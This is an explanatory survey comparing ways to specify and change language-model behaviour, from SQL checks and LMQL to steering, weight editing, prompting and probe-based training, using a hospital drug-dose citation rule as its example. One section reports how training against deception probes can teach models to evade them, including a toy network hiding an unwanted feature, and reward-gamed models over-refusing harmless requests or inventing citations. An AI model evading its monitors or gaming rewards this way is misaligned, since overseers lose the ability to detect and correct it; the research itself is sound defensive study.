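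Goodfire released Silico, a platform for this kind of work, in April 2026 and offers access on request. Users can ask which features drive a model's predictions, check its internals for problems such as undertraining, and look for the causes of errors. Goodfire says that Silico's agent, which it calls a "model neuroscientist", plans and runs experiments, reports the results and learns over time. The company is adding its tools for preference data to Silico, and the agent can write new training examples to counter a problem it finds. Goodfire's long-term goal is for users to write a specification in plain language and have the software predict which data would produce a model that meets it. Goodfire hasn't published results showing how well the agent turns a user's request into a change in a model.

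Developers already use written specifications in training, including Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, but these affect the weights less directly. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model revises draft answers to follow a written principle and judges which of two answers follows it better. The revised answers and judgements become training data. As with the pirate text, a model can learn things from these examples that the principle doesn't mention. Developers can test whether a model's answers follow a clause, but judges may disagree about what the clause requires, as they did in the stress test of OpenAI's document. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the clause caused the behaviour, since the model could have learned it from other data. Training two models that differ only in that clause would give much better evidence. Goodfire's proposal would instead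 apply the constitution to each update, which would at least leave a record of the features that a clause had blocked.

### Can a model learn to evade its probes?

The main objection to intentional design is that it could ruin the tools people need to check a model. If training penalizes a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may become honest, or it may go on deceiving people in a way that the probe no longer detects. The second outcome can happen without any intention to hide, because gradient descent makes whatever changes lower the loss, including changes to the activations that the probe reads. Some critics, including Zvi Mowshowitz, therefore argue against training on such signals at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested using interpretability to test finished models, and such a test would lose its value if the models had been trained on it.

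Goodfire agrees that simple versions have this problem and offers two solutions. One is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so that training can't change the activations that determine the reward. The other is to use different tools for training and testing. Fast probes and autoencoders could guide training, while slower methods, such as agents that investigate a model at length, could check the result. Goodfire concedes that this separation has limits, because many interpretability tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts.

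The experiments support both the objection and the first solution. In the Countdown test, a probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when gradients could pass through its score and change the activations directly. When the score only affected the reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. Fel and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained two models with 7 and 8 billion weights not to give harmful answers. The table shows how well the original probe told harmful answers from safe ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

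| Model | Before training | Gradients pass through the probe | Reward from a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes worked as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues caution that longer training might change this.

When an old probe failed in the language models, a new one usually worked. On Countdown, new probes reached 97% to 98% accuracy, even on the model where the old probe had become almost useless. But a developer needs labelled examples of the behaviour to train a new probe, and may not have any for a kind of deception that nobody has noticed. The tests also used texts that the trained models hadn't written, such as puzzle attempts by the original model. The results show that a trained model still represents cheating in text it reads,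 but they are weaker evidence that a probe would catch new cheating by the model itself.

An experiment on a small artificial network shows how evasion could become harder to detect. Fel and colleagues repeatedly found the direction of an unwanted feature and removed it. When they did this at least every 10 steps, simple probes explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variation. Yet the network still used the feature. Its accuracy was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.806, and it could have reached only 0.652 without the feature. The network had combined the unwanted feature with a permitted one, roughly by multiplying them. A more complex probe could still read the unwanted feature almost perfectly, but only because the researchers knew what to look for.

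A frozen copy also doesn't stop a model from exploiting the reward through the text it writes. Training with the frozen-copy reward cut both models' harmfulness scores from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the models then refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests. After much longer training, they answered with moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen copy still scored as harmless.

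## The eight interfaces compared on precision, speed and expressiveness

Suppose a hospital wants its chatbot to follow the instruction "Cite a source whenever you state a drug dose, and otherwise behave as before." None of the eight interfaces can both express the whole request and guarantee the result, because those with exact meanings have no term for "drug dose" and those that accept the sentence rely on a model to interpret it.

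### One request in eight interfaces

Write *f* for the original model, *f′* for the changed one and *x* for any prompt. The request then has two parts:

$$\text{dose}(f'(x)) \Rightarrow \text{cites}(f'(x)), \qquad \text{not dose}(f(x)) \Rightarrow f'(x) = f(x).$$

The second part is too strict for a model that picks tokens at random, because even an unchanged model will answer the same prompt differently. A tester can run the original model twice on each prompt, note how often the two answers differ in substance, and require that the changed model differ from the original no more often.

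The same test works for any interface that changes the model. It needs questions that call for a dose, medical questions that don't, and unrelated prompts. If 300 answers in a row state a dose and cite a source, the failure rate is probably below 1%, since a model that failed 1% of the time would pass only about once in 20 tries. Someone also has to check that the 300 sources exist and support the dose, which takes ten hours at two minutes each.

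The logical query languages can't state the request, because "dose" is not a number in the network, and they can't change a model anyway. SQL can still help with the test. If software stores the chatbot's answers in a table and labels them, this query counts the violations:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Answers
WHERE states_dose AND NOT cites_source;
```

LARQL accepts only triples. If a user inserted ("drug dose", "requires", "citation"), the model might recite the rule without following it. ROME and similar editors have the same limit.

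In DL2, the user would need two classifiers that score an answer from 0 to 1, *d* for stating a dose and *c* for citing a source. The constraint "*d* ≤ 0.5 or *c* ≥ 0.5" has the loss

$$\max(d - 0.5,\,0)\cdot\max(0.5 - c,\,0).$$

For an answer with dose score *d* = 0.9 and citation score *c* = 0.2, the loss is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Its slope is 0.3 for *d* and −0.4 for *c*, so training discourages doses three-quarters as strongly as it encourages citations. A model that never states a dose satisfies the constraint, so the user has to add others that keep the dose score and all other answers close to the original model's. Training can change any of the weights, and Vehicle couldn't prove that the resulting language model satisfies the constraint.

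LMQL can enforce part of the request while the model writes. In outline, the program would be:

```
argmax
    "{QUESTION}\n"
    for i in range(20):
        "[LINE]"
        if has_dose(LINE):
            "Source: [SOURCE]\n"
from "model"
where
    STOPS_AT(LINE, "\n") and SOURCE in REFERENCES
```

Here `has_dose` is a function the user writes, for instance to look for a number followed by "mg". That check would miss "two tablets twice a day". Every line the function matches gets an entry from the list of references, but the entry may not support the dose.

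A DSPy user would put the request into the metric, and DSPy would change the prompt accordingly. An answer with a dose scores 1 if it cites a source, and any other answer scores 1 if it matches the original model's. An answer that omits a dose the original stated doesn't match, so it scores 0, which closes the loophole in the DL2 version.

Conditional activation steering (CAST) can express "if the request is about a drug dose, cite a source", using one direction to detect the condition and another to make the model cite. It changes the activations only when the condition holds, so it comes closest to "otherwise behave as before". But CAST checks the prompt, not the answer, so "What can I take for a headache?" might not trigger the rule even if the model replies "400 mg of ibuprofen".

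With Goodfire's methods, developers could change the weights during training by lowering the reward whenever one probe detects a dose and another finds no citation. The test would have to check specifically for invented sources, because training on Dolci taught a model to add web links that were nearly all made up.

The remaining interfaces accept the sentence unchanged. Text-to-LoRA would turn it into an adapter, but it was trained on tasks, not rules of conduct. Program-as-Weights suits the smaller job of answering "Does this text state a drug dose?", and the resulting program could serve as `has_dose` in the LMQL query. In weight-space programming, an editing model would receive the sentence, the weights and some rounds of testing. Its successes with language models came from removing obstacles, so it would probably need a target model that already knows the right sources.

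Plain prompting means adding the sentence to the chatbot's instructions. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models followed single requirements of this general kind 98.7% of the time. Fine-tuning needs examples of doses with citations, plus many of the original model's answers to other prompts to preserve the rest of its behaviour.

### The measurements side by side

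The next table lists the main figures for each interface, then for the three ordinary methods. "B" stands for billions of weights. Most rows come from separate studies with different models and tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the interfaces.

| Interface | Can state | Changes | Time to apply | Time to check | Best measured precision | Known side effects | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
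| Logic and SQL queries | Numerical properties | Nothing | – | The query is the check | Exact | None | Llama 3 family to run, a one-input network to verify |
| LARQL | Entity, relation, target | Feed-forward features | Seconds | Half a second per next token | 10 of 10 facts recalled | Perhaps less certainty about related facts | 4B |
| DL2 and Vehicle | Comparisons of numbers | All weights | Up to about two days | Up to 30 seconds per image, often undecided | Proof for 87.2% of images | Accuracy down by up to 12 points | Image classifiers |
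| LMQL and other masks | Form of the output | Choice of tokens | 5–27% slower output | None for form | 100% for form | Valid but wrong answers | GPT-5.4-nano |
| DSPy with GEPA | Anything with a metric | Prompt | 1,839–7,051 runs | Part of the search | 91.85 on a privacy task | Exploits gaps in the metric | GPT-5 mini |
| Conditional steering | Concepts with examples | Activations | Mostly under an hour | Not reported | 90.7% of harmful and 2.2% of harmless requests refused | Some harmless requests refused | 32B |
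| Text-to-LoRA and Program-as-Weights | Task descriptions | Adapter | 2–4 seconds for Program-as-Weights | Not reported | 73.8% exact matches, 50.7% on users' requests | Wrong descriptions make a model worse | 7B, or 284B for documents |
| Weight-space programming | Any description | Chosen weights | 1.8–20.3 hours with tests | 8–10 minutes per 64 problems | MATH-500 from 6.7% to 58.1% | Mostly unmeasured | 27B |
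| Intentional design | Features and probes | Weights, during training | A training run | Not reported | Cheating at chess from 30% to 0.4% or less | Refusals, weaker probes | 70B |
| Prompting | Any text | Input | Seconds | Not reported | 98.7% for single requirements | Small loss of relevance | Frontier models |
| Fine-tuning | Anything with examples | All weights or an adapter | From 51 seconds for a small adapter | Not reported | Concept score up 1.17 of 2 | Relevance down 0.68 of 2 | 175B |
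| Model editing | Entity, relation, target | A few matrices | Not reported | Not reported | 98.9% by probability, 38.5% in free answers | Worse mathematics and programming | 20B |

The interfaces with exact meanings can express the least. Miller, von Dincklage and colleagues (2017), in *Uncanny Valleys in Declarative Language Design*, describe a similar trade-off in programming languages. SQL leaves execution entirely to software, but many questions can't be written in it. Haskell and Prolog can express far more, but their users have to control how the program runs. An interface that accepts English for a neural network seems to avoid this trade-off, since users can state almost anything without controlling the execution, but it is less precise.

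Limited access to a model also narrows the choice of interface. Customers of a closed model can write prompts, run an optimiser such as GEPA and use whatever output formats the provider enforces, but steering, adapters and weight edits require access to its internals.

Most of the "time to check" entries are missing or cover only part of a check, although checking often takes longer than applying the change. Program-as-Weights compiles a description in 2.33 seconds, but the hospital would still need its ten hours for checking. In the comparison of constraint logics, verification took more than twice as long as training. Divinci AI says its procedure for editing a fact, including verification, runs in about two minutes on a laptop, but it did not check how the edited model completes "The capital of France is".

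Testing an edited model only on its new task can miss severe damage. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 edited Qwen2.5-0.5B in two sessions to make it add 7 to a number. The edited models were right 99.3% and 100% of the time. But perplexity (lower is better) was 873.5 after the first session and 24.7 after the second, compared with about 17.3 after sessions that achieved nothing. Both sessions ran out of turns, so Claude may not have considered either edit finished.

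### Comparisons on the same tests

Several studies test different methods on the same tasks, but none covers prompting, steering, model editing and fine-tuning together. AxBench and *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a comparison of 23 methods by Yang and colleagues, include prompting, steering and fine-tuning but not model editing. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, full fine-tuning made Gemma-2-2B express the target concept more strongly than a tailored prompt did (a gain of 1.17 points out of 2, against 0.96), but it also made the answers less relevant (a loss of 0.68 points, against 0.11). The fine-tuning figures come from only 13 concepts, against 50 for the prompt.

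Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared prompting and steering on increasingly specific requests. At the broadest level, a model should sound enthusiastic. At the next it should use celebratory emphasis, and at the most specific it should include the word "hooray". An AI judge scored the answers much as in AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. Averaged over language, personality and sentiment, the results for Gemma-2-9B were:

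| Method | Broadest requests | Most specific requests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.12 |
| RePS (a direction trained on preferred and rejected answers) | 3.02 | 1.92 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 0.09 |

Steering matched the prompt on broad requests, but DiffMean almost never produced a specific word. A citation is also specific, so a rule that steers towards citing with a simple direction would probably produce scholarly-sounding text without the reference. None of these tests includes a condition like the hospital's, because each method pushed the concept into every answer.

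Weight edits are most usefully compared with simpler remedies. In *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026), GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B to improve its answers about when things happen in a video. The model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, as it did on mathematics, and Astra again removed a direction linked to repetition. The edited model scored 4.55 points higher than the original did with reasoning off, but not significantly higher than the original did with reasoning on. It scored 1.35 points lower than the original did with "budget forcing", which cuts reasoning off at a limit and makes the model answer. That gap could be due to chance (confidence interval −2.85 to 0.19), but the edit had no clear advantage over a method that leaves the weights unchanged.

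*Steer2Edit* (2026) uses the same vectors for steering and for permanent weight edits, so differences in how researchers find the vectors can't affect the comparison between the two methods. More studies could copy this design.

Marasini and colleagues put side effects into the score itself. WeightBench gives an edit

$$S = S^{+}\, e^{-2.23D}\,(1 - 0.1u)\,(1 - 0.1e),$$

where $S^+$ is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, *D* is the loss on other tests, and *u* and *e* are the shares of the editing and computing budgets used. An edit that achieves 60% of the possible improvement, costs 10% elsewhere and uses both budgets fully scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.39. On repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.571 but skipped four of the 13 tasks. No model's repair of a language model came close to one fitted with gradients. These averages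 may be too low, because runs that the software flagged for possible rule-breaking counted as zero until someone reviewed them.

WeightBench sets negative values of *D* to zero, so an accidental improvement elsewhere counts as no change. That makes sense for repairs, but the hospital asked for the same behaviour as before, so even an improvement in the chatbot's mathematics would be a side effect. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised unrelated scores.

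### Filling gaps in a statement

The hospital's sentence leaves several questions open. Does "two tablets" count as a dose? What if the user mentions the dose first? If the model can produce a dose but no source, should it withhold the dose or give it unsourced? Every compiler has to resolve these questions.

In a database, the open questions mostly concern speed and the order of rows. Even so, users can come to rely on choices that nobody promised them. Miller and colleagues encountered this at Google with Yedalog, a logic language for analysing data. They asked its users to write the factorial function, which multiplies all whole numbers up to *N*, and 80% submitted something like this:

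```
fact(0) = 1.
fact(N) = N * fact(N-1) :- N >= 1.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". Yedalog was allowed to evaluate the two parts of the second rule in either order. If it tests `N >= 1` first, the rule stops at zero and the program works. If it computes `fact(N-1)` first, it goes on to the factorial of −1, then of −2, and so on, without ever reaching the test. In practice, the software always happened to use the safe order. The `&&` operator would have forced that order, but no one used it, although the documentation explained the problem.

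Miller and colleagues concluded that too many programs depended on the order for them to change it, whatever the documentation said. People learn a language by using it, so any improvement in the software can become something its developers have to keep. One remedy the team considered was to make the safe order an official rule.

Language models fill gaps in what an instruction means as well as in how to carry it out. For *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They left some requirements out of each prompt and measured how often the model met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, it met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather when it matters. The hospital's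 rule is conditional, so a model is unlikely to follow it reliably unless someone states it.

The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are probably better at guessing unstated requirements. But providers don't protect users' expectations the way Yedalog's designers tried to. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Across model updates, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

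A compiler could ask the user instead of guessing. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) summarises a study which found that follow-up exchanges help coding agents solve vaguely described problems, but that the agents have trouble noticing when a description is vague. Program-as-Weights partly addresses this problem because its rewritten description lets users see some of the guesses before they run the program.

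### Combining statements

Real applications need many statements at once. *What Prompts Don't Say* reports that with 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o met each of them 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 70B 79.7%. If failures were independent, GPT-4o would meet all 19 in only about 5% of its answers, compared with 78% if it kept the 98.7% rate it achieved on single requirements. Failures probably cluster in the same answers, so the true figure should be higher than 5%, but the decline is still large. Some requirements conflicted, such as different rules for formatting a product description, but others failed without any obvious conflict. For instance, GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

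Suppose the hospital adds a second rule, "Never include references in answers to patients." Given both rules in a prompt, a model might follow either one, and which one it follows might vary between answers. In LMQL, no text would be permitted in the `SOURCE` gap, so the developer would notice the conflict the first time a patient asked about a dose. But the two rules are logically compatible, because a model that never states a dose obeys both. DL2 could train the model never to state a dose, and the model would pass verification.

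With edits to facts, the outcome depends on the method. Suppose two users give Atlantis different capitals. If ROME applies the edits one after the other to the same key, the second replaces the first. MEMIT can store both in one batch. If *k* is the shared key and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the changes that the two facts require, its formula gives

$$\Delta k = \frac{q}{1 + 2q}\,(r_1 + r_2), \qquad q = k^{\top}C^{-1}k.$$

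For large *q*, this is close to the average of the two changes, so the layer stores a value about halfway between the two capitals. Neither formula produces a warning. A database can reject the second entry if its designer declared that each country has only one capital.

Adapters and steering vectors also combine by addition. Two LoRA adapters on the same layer give

$$h = W_0x + B_1A_1x + B_2A_2x,$$

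but if each was trained alone, nothing in training prepared either for the other's effect on later layers. The udon in Parmesan sauce, which came from averaging two recipe adapters, shows that the result can be a blend that neither source contains. Different kinds of interface can work well together, though, as when steering and a prompt followed more format instructions than either did alone.

One remedy for prompts is to state fewer requirements. Yang and colleagues built an optimiser that searches for the best subset to include and leaves out those the model follows anyway. With Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the average success rate over all the requirements by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. They also tried COPRO, one of DSPy's optimisers, which gave consistent gains only when its metric checked every requirement separately. But requirements the optimiser leaves out are more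 likely to fail after the next model update, so developers have to keep testing for them.
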